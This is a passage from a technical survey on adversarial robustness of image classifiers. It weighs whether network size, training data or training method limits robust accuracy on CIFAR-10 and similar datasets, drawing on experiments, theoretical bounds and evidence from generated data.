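Width 10 is no better than width 5 when $\lambda$ is fixed, but it is slightly better under both kinds of training when $\lambda$ is tuned separately for each width. Researchers had often tuned $\lambda$ on small networks, where training takes little compute, and then reused the same value on wide ones. This hid part of the benefit of width.

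The row for $\lambda=1$ uses the same architecture, data and radius as Li and Li's experiment, and apparently the same loss. The two results are almost identical at width 10, at about 50.1%, but Wu and colleagues' networks are 4.6 points more robust at widths 1 and 5. Going from width 1 to width 10, a hundredfold increase in size, therefore adds 6.7 points in Li and Li's experiment but only 2.1 in Wu and colleagues'. Between widths 5 and 10, robustness rises by 3.8 points in Li and Li's experiment and drops slightly in Wu and colleagues'. The most likely cause of these differences is the training schedule. Li and Li trained for twice as long, whereas Wu and colleagues halved the learning rate after every pass from the 75th on, specifically to prevent overfitting.

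### More accurate but no more stable

Wu and colleagues split robust accuracy into two requirements. The network must classify the original image correctly, and its answer must be stable, meaning that no change within the attack radius alters it. With TRADES at $\lambda=6$, increasing the width from 1 to 10 raised clean accuracy from 76.3% to 84.9% but lowered the share of stable images from 69.3% to 67.3%. The wider network was more robust only because it classified more of the original images correctly.

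They explain the loss of stability with a result about fully connected networks of width $m$ and depth $H$ whose weights stay close to their random starting values. In such networks, the slope of the loss anywhere in the ball is at most of order $\sqrt{mH}$. This is only an upper limit, so the loss can be steeper in wider networks but doesn't have to be. Their measurements are more convincing, since the steepest slope the attack encountered during training generally increased with width. Bubeck and Sellke's law doesn't imply that training will use extra parameters to make the fit smoother, and training didn't do so in these experiments.

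The size explanation concerns images that a network classifies correctly but misclassifies under attack. With TRADES and the best $\lambda$, their share was 25.8% at width 1, 26.0% at width 5 and 25.8% at width 10. The hundredfold increase in parameters raised clean and robust accuracy by the same 8.4 points, so the share did not change. In Li and Li's experiment, it fell slightly, from 39.2% to 36.0%.

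Comparing networks with equal clean accuracy also isolates the effect of size. The width-5 network with $\lambda=9$ and the width-10 network with $\lambda=15$ both classify 82.8% of clean test images correctly. Their robust accuracies are 55.3% and 56.0%, so having four times as many parameters raised robust accuracy by about 0.6 points.

The advantage of wider networks holds for more than one attack and dataset. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the best robust accuracy against PGD rose from 24.3% at width 1 to 31.6% at width 5 and 33.0% at width 10. On CIFAR-10, the ranking of widths was the same under three other attacks once $\lambda$ was tuned.

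### Depth and the placement of parameters

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) varied depth as well as width. They kept the data and training method fixed, used early stopping, and tested each network against a mix of attacks stronger than PGD alone. A 28-layer network of width 10, with 36 million parameters, reached 50.8% robust test accuracy on average over ten runs. A 34-layer network of width 20, with 186 million parameters, reached 52.9%.

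Depth improved robustness even when the parameter count hardly changed. A 46-layer network of width 15 and a 28-layer network of width 20 both have about 146 million parameters and take equally long to train, but the deeper one was 0.96 points more robust. When both were trained with 500,000 additional images, the advantage was 0.66 points. Gowal and colleagues then trained two large networks with their best techniques combined. The one with 186 million parameters reached 56.86% and the one with 267 million reached 57.20%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

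Robustness also depends on where a network's parameters are. *GRAPE* (2026), a method that starts with a small network and adds capacity during adversarial training, builds on an earlier finding that shrinking the last stage of a network can make it more robust. In WideResNet-34, the last of the three stages holds about three quarters of all parameters, so a network can lose many of its parameters and become more robust. This is hard to explain by the total number of parameters alone.

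### What recent experiments hold fixed

Unequal training time can distort a comparison of network sizes even when the networks are trained without attacks. von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks of different widths on MNIST until each reached 99% training accuracy, then measured the average distance from an image to the decision boundary. They had predicted that this distance would grow with width, but in some experiments it did not. The narrowest networks had needed up to seven passes through the data and the widest only two, and extra passes push the boundary further away. When every network trained for seven passes, the distance grew with width across the whole range.

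*Concave Certificates* (2026) reports the gap between training and test accuracy for networks adversarially trained on only 1,000 MNIST images. The networks had two, four or six layers and varied in width, with ten runs per setting. Many classical bounds on generalization grow with network size, but the gap did not grow sharply as the networks became wider or deeper. This is evidence against the idea that large networks overfit simply because they are large, but it is little help in judging whether they are large enough.

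*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a much stronger effect of size, with the success rate of attacks falling by 13.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. But the models also differ in architecture, training method and training data, so the trend can't be attributed to size alone. The paper's attacks include random perturbations, geometric masks and image corruptions, none of which searches for the worst image within a fixed radius.

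### About three points for every tenfold increase

The gains in the controlled CIFAR-10 experiments agree more closely when each is divided by the number of tenfold increases in parameters, as in the last column below. One row comes from networks that Wu and colleagues trained with extra unlabelled images and a rule that sets $\lambda$ automatically.

| Experiment | What else stayed fixed | Parameters | Gain in robust test accuracy | Gain per tenfold increase |
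|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Li | Loss, 200 passes | × 99 | 6.7 points | 3.4 points |
| Wu and colleagues, adversarial training | $\lambda=1$ | × 99 | 2.1 points | 1.1 points |
| Wu and colleagues, TRADES | $\lambda=6$ | × 99 | 6.4 points | 3.2 points |
| Wu and colleagues, TRADES | Nothing in the loss; best $\lambda$ per width | × 99 | 8.4 points | 4.2 points |
| Wu and colleagues, extra images | Rule for setting $\lambda$ | × 4 | 1.8 points | 3.0 points |
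| Gowal and colleagues | Loss, early stopping | × 5 | 2.1 points | 3.0 points |

Such a slow rise is compatible with an exponential requirement. If Li and Li's trend continued, robust accuracy would reach the 86% clean accuracy of their largest network after nearly eleven more tenfold increases in size, at about $2\times10^{18}$ parameters. Four points don't justify extending a line that far, but an exponential law with a small constant would fit this estimate, which is about $2^{0.02d}$ at CIFAR-10's dimension. The estimate is also far below the $10^{602}$ parameters of the hard grid.

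The same rise is compatible with a shortage of data. Larger networks often do better on new examples even after they fit their training set, because training finds a different solution, not because the smaller network could not represent a good one. In double descent, a well-known example, test error rises as networks become just large enough to fit the training data, then falls as they grow further. Rice and colleagues found double descent in adversarially trained networks too, although it did not explain the decline in robust accuracy during training. Mądry and colleagues also saw clean accuracy rise with width under ordinary training, but researchers do not conclude from this that recognizing clean photographs takes exponentially many parameters.

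A more basic obstacle is that the theorem concerns how the required size grows with the dimension $d$, while all of these CIFAR-10 experiments keep $d$ at 3,072. A better test would use the same pictures at several resolutions and find the smallest network that reaches a given robust accuracy at each one. *Concave Certificates* comes closest, with inputs of 196, 784 and 3,136 dimensions and a network of fixed width and depth. The gap between training and test accuracy was larger at 196 dimensions than at 3,136. One would expect the opposite if higher dimension made robustness harder, but the experiment measures the gap, not the size a network needs. Enlarging a picture also moves the classes further apart in the $\ell_2$ norm, which makes an attack of the same radius weaker.

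A larger network's success does not establish that the smaller one had reached its limit. WideResNet-34-10 has 50.1% robust accuracy in Li and Li's experiment and 56.4% with Wu and colleagues' best version of TRADES. The network size and training images are the same in both cases, yet the 6.3-point difference is almost as large as Li and Li's gain from using a hundred times as many parameters.

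## Whether real data are easier than the worst case

The exponential lower bound holds for the worst labelings of an artificial grid, and photographs may be much easier to classify robustly. Li and colleagues give a similar warning about their result on separated classes. They split a data distribution into two factors,

$$\mathcal P(X,Y)=\mathcal P(Y\mid X)\,\mathcal P(X),$$

where $\mathcal P(X)$ describes which images occur and $\mathcal P(Y\mid X)$ how their labels depend on them. Real data could be easier on either count. Photographs may fill only a tiny part of pixel space, or their labels may follow a simple rule.

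### How far apart the classes are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each image in four datasets to the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest distances. The last column is the ratio $\delta/\varepsilon$, which would be 1 if the balls around two training images of different classes touched.

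| Dataset | Usual radius $\delta$ | Training to training | Test to training | $\delta/\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.29 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.66 |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.06 |

In all four datasets the classes are more than $2\delta$ apart, so some classifier is robust on all of these images. This also holds for MNIST at the larger radius of 0.3 that Li and Li used, since its separation of 0.737 is more than $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few bad images. In SVHN, for example, one picture appears twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5.

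Adding images can reduce the smallest distance found between classes but never increase it, so a sample tends to overstate how far apart the classes are. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that close pairs must be rare if none appear in the test sets. Their answer is reasonable because robust error is the share of images that fail, which a few close pairs hardly affect.

However, separation between classes does not show that the labels are simple. When Yang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the smallest distance between differently labelled training images was still 0.125, twice the separation that an attack of radius 8/255 requires. The average distance from a training image to the nearest one with a different label was 0.476 with random labels and 0.479 with the real ones, so by pixel distance alone, the real classes are hardly better separated than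 random ones. On MNIST the difference is larger, with averages of 0.902 for random labels and 0.990 for real ones.

### A robust function is not yet a small network

From separation, Yang and colleagues derive a robust classifier for any number of classes. If the classes $\mathcal X_1,\dots,\mathcal X_C$ are at least $2r$ apart, let

$$f_i(x)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,\mathcal X_i)}{r}$$

and choose the class with the smallest value. For an image of class $y$, $f_y$ is 0 and all the other values are at least 2. An attack of less than $r$ changes each value by less than 1, so $f_y$ remains the smallest. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is not inherent and that current training methods are to blame for it.

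To check that networks can represent such classifiers, researchers trained standard architectures on the test images as well as the training images. The CIFAR-10 network then reached 99.99% robust accuracy on the test images. But this shows only that the network robustly memorized 10,000 more images, not that a network of that size could be robust on images outside the training and test sets.

Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the robust test accuracy of TRADES from 48.6% to 52.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.1% to 63.2% on SVHN. On SVHN the robust generalization gap fell from 24 points to 6, mostly because robust training accuracy dropped from 82% to 69%. Since the architecture stayed the same, some of the original error was due to training and not to network size. Most of the error remained, though, and these experiments don't show whether a better method would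 have removed it.

Li and colleagues reply that a robust function may be too complicated for a network of reasonable size. Their robust function $f^*$ compares an input's distances to the two classes. To compute it exactly, a network would need the distance to every possible image in each class. Their cell-by-cell approximation takes about $(\varepsilon-\delta)^{-d}$ parameters. The separation measured for CIFAR-10 gives $\varepsilon=0.106$ and $\varepsilon-\delta=0.075$, so the approximation would need roughly $10^{3460}$ parameters. A far smaller network might also work, but separation alone does not guarantee that one exists.

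### Images on a low-dimensional surface

Photographs of an object vary with the camera's position, the lighting and the object's shape, so they vary in far fewer ways than 3,072 independent colour values could. Many researchers therefore suppose that natural images lie on or near a surface, called a manifold, with far fewer dimensions. Its number of dimensions, $k$, is called the intrinsic dimension.

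For two classes on a smooth surface of this kind, Li and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with

$$\tilde O\Big(\Big(\frac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon-\delta}\Big)^{\tilde k}\Big),\qquad \tilde k=O(k\log d),$$

parameters can have zero robust test error. They cover the surface with small patches and project each patch onto $\tilde k$ dimensions in a way that nearly preserves relative distances. A subnetwork approximates $f^*$ on each projected patch, and further layers blend the results together. They summarize the size as $\exp(O(k))$, but this leaves out the factors that involve $d$. For a fixed $k$, the bound grows like $\exp(O(\log^2 d))$, which is slower than any exponential in $d$ but faster than any polynomial.

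The theorem assumes that the attacker stays on the surface, so that every attacked image is itself a possible natural image. Ordinary pixel attacks violate this assumption by adding faint patterns that no camera would record, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the resulting images.

Still, a network can resist such attacks without being exponentially large in $d$. We can choose a finite set of natural images such that every natural image lies within some distance $r<\varepsilon-\delta$ of a chosen one. Each image has the same class as the chosen image near it, because the classes are $2\varepsilon$ apart. After any pixel attack, the image is still within $r+\delta<\varepsilon$ of that chosen image. The robust memorizer of Yu and colleagues gives the right label throughout cubes of that radius, using about $12d$ parameters for each chosen image. On a $k$-dimensional surface, the number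 of chosen images grows like $(1/r)^k$, so this network can resist all pixel attacks with a number of parameters exponential in $k$ but only linear in $d$.

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order

$$\Big(2\varepsilon\sqrt{d/k}\Big)^{-k/2}$$

for some pair of classes on any closed surface with non-negative Ricci curvature, a condition on how volume grows with distance. They place many points on the surface at least $2\varepsilon$ apart and count labelings as in the grid proof. The bound treats the surface's volume as a constant, and it fails for very small surfaces. A sphere less than $2\varepsilon$ across, for instance, has no two points that far apart.

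A more serious limitation is that the proof uses only the labels at the chosen points and involves no attack. The same bound therefore applies to clean error, so the theorem does not show that robustness is harder to achieve than clean accuracy for data on a surface. The hard grid does show this if only $k$ of the pixels vary and the rest stay constant. One weight and one bias are then enough to classify the clean data, while robustness needs at least about $K^{(k-1)/2}$ parameters.

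### What the intrinsic dimension of images implies

If data fill $k$ dimensions evenly, the number of neighbours within a distance $r$ of an image grows like $r^k$, so the distances to its nearest neighbours give an estimate of $k$. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used this method to get estimates of 7 to 13 for MNIST, 9 to 19 for SVHN, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on how many neighbours they used. They tested the method on images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of numbers into an image. When they let only ten of the numbers vary, the estimates were about ten.

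Other estimates vary more. *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2019) lists three estimates for each dataset, ranging from 9 to 28 for CIFAR-10 and from 13 to 37 for MNIST. In *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), most methods estimated 8 to 15 dimensions for images of the digit 1, but one estimated 85. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) finds that reducing the resolution of handwritten character images can lower their estimated dimension, and it estimates about 40 dimensions for clothing images of only 12 × 12 pixels.

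The next table shows what Pope and colleagues' range for CIFAR-10 would imply at the measured separation.

| Calculation for CIFAR-10 | $k=13$ | $k=26$ |
|---|---|---|
| Enough, attacks on the surface (Li and colleagues) | $10^{300}$ | $10^{600}$ |
| Enough, all pixel attacks (robust memorizer) | $10^{20}$ | $10^{30}$ |
| Necessary for some labels (hard grid on $k$ pixels, $K=4$) | 4,000 | 30 million |
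| Necessary for some labels (surface theorem) | below 1 | below 1 |

These are rough orders of magnitude. The first row sets $\tilde k=k\ln d$ and ignores all constants. The second row estimates how many images would reduce the typical nearest-neighbour distance from about 0.48, its value for the 50,000 training images, to 0.075, assuming the dimension stays the same at smaller scales. The surface theorem gives no useful result here, because $2\varepsilon\sqrt{d/k}$ exceeds 1 for every $k$ below about 138.

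The third row weakens the size explanation considerably, because exponential growth in $k$ no longer makes robustness clearly impossible at practical network sizes. WideResNet-34-10 already has more parameters than the lower bound for hard data with about the same intrinsic dimension and separation as CIFAR-10. Such data could still require a much larger network, since a network of modest depth would need closer to $K^{k-1}$ parameters, which is about 17 million for $k=13$ but $10^{15}$ for $k=26$.

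The upper estimates are far too high for at least one dataset. On MNIST, with $k=7$ and radius 0.1, the method in the second row gives an estimate of nearly three trillion parameters, but Yang and colleagues reached 98.7% robust test accuracy with an ordinary seven-layer network. The labels of handwritten digits have structure that counting images doesn't capture.

### What smooth labels would buy

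In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) add an assumption about that structure and prove that a network can fit its training set perfectly under attack and still be robust on new data. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that input $x$ has the label $+1$. Their theorem for two classes assumes the following.

- The inputs are spread over their domain roughly as evenly as under a uniform distribution.
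- The classes are at least $2\delta$ apart.
- Labels are fairly certain, with $|\eta(x)-\tfrac12|>\zeta$ for every input and some $\zeta>0$.
- The function $\eta$ is smooth, with bounded derivatives up to order $\alpha$.
- The radius $\delta$ is less than a sixth of the smallest distance between any two training inputs, even of the same class.

Infinitely many networks with

$$O\Big(\zeta^{-d/\alpha}\log\tfrac1\zeta+N\Big)$$

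parameters then minimize the adversarial training loss and have low robust test error. One part of such a network approximates $2\eta-1$, and another stores the given label in a cube around each training input. The stored cubes use $4d$ units each, so the term $N$ hides a factor of $d$, as in the earlier constructions.

The expected robust error exceeds the lowest possible error by at most a constant times $((4+2C_0)\delta)^dN$, where $C_0$ can be as small as desired. This excess comes from wrongly labelled training examples. The network stores the wrong label within $\delta$ of such an example, and an attacker can move any input within $2\delta$ of the example into that region. The affected inputs therefore fill a cube with sides of $4\delta$. Shi and colleagues prove a matching lower bound of order $(4\delta)^dN$ when the labels are noisy. With CIFAR-10's dimension, radius and sample size,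 $(4\delta)^dN$ is about $10^{-2764}$. The number is this small because the calculation assumes that inputs are spread through the whole pixel space, and photographs are not.

The smoothness assumption removes the exponential term. For $\zeta=0.4$ and $d=3{,}072$, the factor $\zeta^{-d/\alpha}$ is about $10^{1222}$ when $\alpha=1$, about $10^{12}$ when $\alpha=100$, and only 2.5 when $\alpha=d$. Shi and colleagues conclude that when the labels have smoothness of order $d$, a network needs only about as many parameters as training examples.

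But the constants can still make the required network size exponential in $d$. If the derivatives are bounded by $B$ instead of 1, the factor becomes $(B/\zeta)^{d/\alpha}$. Labels that alternate along a grid with $K$ steps need $B$ to be about $(\pi K)^\alpha$, which makes the factor at least $(\pi K)^d$, however large $\alpha$ is. The constant hidden by the $O$ can also depend on $d$ and $\alpha$. The approximation method combines local polynomials, and a polynomial of degree $d$ in $d$ variables can have about $4^d$ coefficients. So the theorem guarantees a small robust network only for labels that vary very slowly across pixel space. This assumption excludes the random labels of the hard grid.

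CIFAR-10 also fails the condition on the radius. Shi and colleagues argue that high-dimensional data can meet it because $N^{-1/d}$ is close to 1, but this is only an upper limit on half the distance between the closest training inputs. In their experiment with random labels, Yang and colleagues found two training images 0.125 apart, which allows a radius of at most 0.021, below the usual 0.031. The condition may be stricter than necessary, since overlap between images of the same class does little harm. If it applied only to images of different classes, the limit would be 0.035, and CIFAR-10 would narrowly meet the condition.

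### Human vision as an existence proof

People recognize photographs after changes that fool ordinary networks. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, take this as proof that classifiers with high robust accuracy exist. Human vision also limits how large such a classifier has to be. A human brain has an estimated $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses. However one converts synapses to parameters, the total is far below the $10^{602}$ of the hard grid. But it is about a million times the size of the networks that researchers train on CIFAR-10, so human vision is compatible with the milder claim that those networks are too small.

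Human robustness is harder to measure. In an early test, *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), 349 people correctly classified about 90% of moderately altered handwritten digits, only slightly below their accuracy on the originals. More recently, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would correctly classify about 90% of CIFAR-10 test images after an attack on their best network, which scored 74%. They showed people the attacked images that the network misclassified and assumed that people would get all the others right. The estimate implies that people were right about 60% of the time on the images they were shown.

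Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the remaining 10% to attacks that changed images so much that their original labels no longer fit. In one altered image of a horse, for example, people no longer saw a horse. This is consistent with the separation measurements, which compare unaltered photographs. A classifier that is robust in the theorem's sense would still have to label that image "horse", so human accuracy is not an upper limit on network accuracy.

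All of these attacks targeted networks, but robust accuracy depends on the worst change for the classifier being tested. Human accuracy on such images is therefore only an upper limit on human robustness, and PGD cannot be run on a brain to find the worst change. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, came closer to a direct test by using adversarially trained networks to design changes that might also work on people. They showed each image for a fifth of a second and asked people to choose among nine categories. Changes designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect, but changes of the same $\ell_2$ size designed with a robust network altered about 90% of people's answers.

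At that size, 30 in the $\ell_2$ norm, an evenly spread change would shift each colour value by about 20 brightness steps, well above the usual 8, so the experiment doesn't show that people fail at the usual radius. But the change that lowered people's accuracy was only about twice as large as the one that lowered robust networks' accuracy by the same amount, and an attack designed for the human visual system would presumably require a smaller change. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. At even shorter viewing times, attacks designed on ordinary networks can also have some effect. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) cites a 2018 experiment by Elsayed and colleagues that lowered human accuracy by about 10% at 60 to 70 milliseconds.

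Human vision is thus good evidence that photographs are easier than the grid, and that more robustness is possible than CIFAR-10 networks have shown. It is weaker evidence that some classifier, whatever its size, comes close to perfect robustness.

### Testing whether natural labels look random

Real images contain something like the faint signal that reveals the label on the hard grid. Prach and Lampert projected images onto directions that account for only a tiny part of the variation between images, and networks could still classify the projected images accurately. An attacker can easily overwrite a signal this faint.

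The evidence is against completely random labels, though. After 50,000 examples from the hard grid, a learner would still be near chance under attack, whereas networks trained on as many CIFAR-10 images do far better. Prach and Lampert also found that more training data reliably raises robust accuracy. Most natural labels must therefore follow a rule that survives the attack. A minority of images could still have labels that are effectively random once the faint signal is gone.

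One could look for such a minority by finding the smallest network that robustly fits $N$ images with their natural labels, then repeating the search with random labels. Each additional image with a random label requires more capacity. If natural labels kept requiring a similar increase per image as $N$ grew, networks would in effect have to store the images one by one, as on the grid. If the required size levelled off instead, a compact rule would exist. Continued growth would be harder to interpret than levelling off, because training might fail to find the smallest network.

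A more direct test could adapt an experiment by Pope and colleagues, who used a GAN to produce 32 × 32 pixel images of two dog breeds with intrinsic dimensions of at most 16, 32, 64 and 128. Without attacks, networks needed more training images as the intrinsic dimension rose, while changing the number of pixels made little difference. The adapted experiment would measure the smallest network that reaches a given accuracy under attack at each dimension. Because the GAN can supply as many training images as needed, a shortage of data could not explain the results. The size explanation predicts that the required network size would multiply with each added dimension under attack but grow slowly without attacks.

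## Whether data run short before parameters do

A network with enough parameters to represent a robust classifier can still fail to learn one if it has too few training images to identify it. Schmidt and colleagues attribute the gap between robust training and test accuracy at least partly to a shortage of data. A shortage of parameters can produce the same gap, but researchers can distinguish the two causes by adding images without changing the network. On CIFAR-10, adding images has improved robust accuracy more than making the network a hundred times larger did.

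### Two Gaussian clouds

Schmidt and colleagues study a problem in which a learner needs one example for clean accuracy but many for robust accuracy. A fair coin picks the label $y=\pm1$, and the input is

$$x=y\mu+\tau z,$$

where $\mu$ is an unknown vector of length $\sqrt d$, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1, and $z$ is standard Gaussian noise. The noise level is $\tau=c\,d^{1/4}$ for a small constant $c$. In high dimensions the noise in each coordinate is much larger than the signal, but there are many coordinates to add up.

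From one example $(x,y)$, the learner can build the linear classifier with weights $w=yx$. For a new example $(x',y')$, the score $y'\langle w,x'\rangle$ is $d$ on average, and its random part is typically about $\tau^2\sqrt d=c^2d$. If $c$ is small, the score is almost always positive, which means the predicted label is correct.

An attacker can lower the score by $\delta\|w\|_1$ by moving every coordinate a distance $\delta$ against the sign of its weight. The weights are mostly noise of size $\tau$, so the score falls by roughly $\delta\tau d$. Random errors in the weights largely cancel on clean inputs, but under attack they all lower the score. Averaging $N$ examples reduces the noise in each weight to $\tau/\sqrt N$ and the drop in score to about $\delta\tau d/\sqrt N$. This drop is smaller than $d$ when $N$ exceeds $\delta^2\tau^2$, which is of order $\delta^2\sqrt d$.

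Schmidt and colleagues prove that no other learner can do much better. With fewer than about $\delta^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, the expected robust error of any learner is close to one half. In the proof, they draw $\mu$ at random and let $v$ be the learner's best estimate of it. With few examples, every coordinate of $v$ is smaller than $\delta$, so the attacker can subtract $v$ from positive inputs and add it to negative ones. Given the training examples, the two classes then have the same distribution, so any classifier is wrong half the time. Someone who knew $\mu$ could still tell the classes apart, because the coordinates of $\mu$ are too large for the attacker to cancel.

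The robust classifier here is $\mathrm{sgn}\langle\mu,x\rangle$, which has only $d$ parameters. Data are therefore the only thing in short supply.

But the shortage is mild at CIFAR-10's dimension. Suppose $c$ is such that one example gives a clean error of about 1%. With $d=3{,}072$ and $\delta=\tfrac14$, the one-example classifier is wrong about half the time under attack, but a classifier that averages five examples has a robust error below 1%. The lower bound is weaker still, since it forces a large robust error on every one-example learner only above roughly 800,000 dimensions. The model is proof that robustness can need more data, but it doesn't explain a shortage as large as the one on CIFAR-10.

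How much data a learner needs also depends on the architecture. In a second model from Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ and matches a class pattern slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness than for clean accuracy. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to $\pm1$ needs one example for both clean and robust accuracy, at any perturbation radius below 1.

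The same idea worked on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly black or white. Schmidt and colleagues replaced a network's first layer with two fixed thresholding filters that undo most of the attack on these pixels. The network then needed significantly fewer images to reach a given robust accuracy. The original layer could have learned these filters, so the change only reduced the network's capacity. Thresholding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels are not close to binary.

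Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on random subsets of three datasets, choosing the best network size and training radius for each subset. The networks needed many more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach the same accuracy without an attack. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

### The hard grid is short of both

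The hard grid requires exponentially many examples as well as exponentially many parameters. If the labels are random and the attacker has erased the signal, a learner of any size can only guess the labels of grid points it has not seen. After $N$ examples, its expected robust error is therefore at least $\tfrac12(1-N/m)$, where $m=K^{d-1}$ is the number of grid points.

On the board with sixteen points, a learner that has seen eight of them has an expected robust error of at least 25%. If the eight examples are random draws, some probably repeat, and the bound rises to $\tfrac12(15/16)^8$, or about 30%. To reach an expected error of 1%, the learner must see at least 98% of the points. At CIFAR-10's dimension with $K=15$, that is about $10^{3612}$ examples.

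| Data | Examples for clean accuracy | Examples for robust accuracy | Parameters for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian clouds | 1 | about $\delta^2\sqrt d$ | $d$ |
| Binary coordinates | 1 | 1, with rounding | order $d$ |
| Hard grid, random labels | order $d/\beta^2$ for clean error $\beta$ | order $K^{d-1}$ | at least about $K^{(d-1)/2}$ |

On the grid, the number of examples needed is roughly the square of the smallest possible number of parameters.

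A defender of the size explanation can reply that Li and colleagues' bound holds even with unlimited data, because it does not involve a training set. Even someone who knew all $m$ labels in advance, and so needed no examples, could not encode them in a small network.

This reply is correct, and it shows that the size bound is a separate result from the sample bound. But it doesn't help diagnose a trained network. On the hard grid with random labels, data and parameters are both short, and fixing either shortage would leave the other, so a failure there is no evidence for one cause over the other. Networks trained on photographs might lack data, parameters, both or neither.

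### Unlabelled images

If a network becomes more robust when it trains on more images, its size was not what held it at the earlier accuracy.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, added 500,000 images to the 50,000 of CIFAR-10. They took them from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 itself came, and excluded any close to a test image. Their method has three steps:

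1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled images, without attacks.
2. Let this network label the extra images.
3. Train a new network adversarially on all the images, using the TRADES loss.

The resulting 28-layer network of width 10 reached 62.5% robust accuracy at radius 8/255, compared with 55.4% for an earlier TRADES network trained without the extra images. Clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) appeared at about the same time and also drew on Tiny Images. Carmon and colleagues describe its results as comparable to theirs.

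SVHN allowed a more controlled comparison because it comes with 531,000 extra labelled images, which Carmon and colleagues could use with or without the labels. At radius 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% with the 73,000 core images alone, 86.0% when the extra images were added without labels, and 86.4% when they were added with labels, so almost all of the gain came from the additional images.

They also explain why labels matter so little. In the Gaussian model, a classifier that is accurate on clean data but not robust can label new inputs well enough for their average to reveal $\mu$. The learner still needs as many inputs as before, up to a constant factor, but few of them need labels. On the hard grid, a hyperplane could also label any number of clean points, but the learner would still have to see nearly all of them.

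The gains diminish as images accumulate. On CIFAR-10, the first 100,000 unlabelled images gave about half the improvement of all 500,000. Carmon and colleagues caution that this trend is hard to judge because the training was difficult to tune.

### Generated images

Real photographs are limited, but a generative model can produce as many images as a trainer wants. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, used a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into new ones. They trained it only on the CIFAR-10 training set and generated 100 million images. The table gives robust test accuracy at radius 8/255 under a mix of strong attacks.

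| Network | Parameters | Original images only | With 100 million generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | about 11 million | 50.64% | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 54.44% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 57.14% | 66.10% |

The smallest network trained with generated images is more robust than the largest trained without them, although it has only about 1/24 as many parameters. Size still helps, since the largest network leads by 7.6 points in the last column. But when trained on the original images alone, all three networks were less robust than their size allows.

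The networks in the last column also trained for longer. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) removed this difference by training WideResNet-28-10 for a fixed number of steps and varying only how many generated images were available. The next table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for the network saved by early stopping and the network at the end of training.

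| Generated images | Early stopping | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting in the narrow sense disappears at about 500,000 generated images. The robust generalization gap shrinks because test accuracy rises and training accuracy falls. One would expect test accuracy to rise if data had been short. The fall in training accuracy could mean that the network no longer has enough parameters to memorize every image, but the network is also trained on each image less often.

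Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau after 500,000 images to insufficient capacity, but their own results suggest that short training was a large part of the reason. In these runs the network processed only 20 million images, including repeats, so it never processed most of the 50 million generated images. In a separate series with 20 million generated images and larger batches, training the same network six times as long raised robust accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%.

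Those gains had almost stopped by the end, as the last third of training added only 0.17 points. WideResNet-70-16, with seven times as many parameters, reached 70.69% using 50 million images. So network size may have become a limit at around 67% for this training method, but it was not the limit at 54%.

### Where the extra information comes from

The success of generated images is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the data explanation. A diffusion model trained on 50,000 photographs cannot add facts about the world that those photographs lack, but it does add assumptions, built into its design and training, about how images vary. With those assumptions, the original photographs were enough to train a more robust classifier than ordinary adversarial training produced from the same photographs.

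Generated images also add to the evidence that photographs don't have random labels like those on the hard grid. A generator trained on some of the grid's points could label the others no better than chance, so its images would not help a network resist attacks there.

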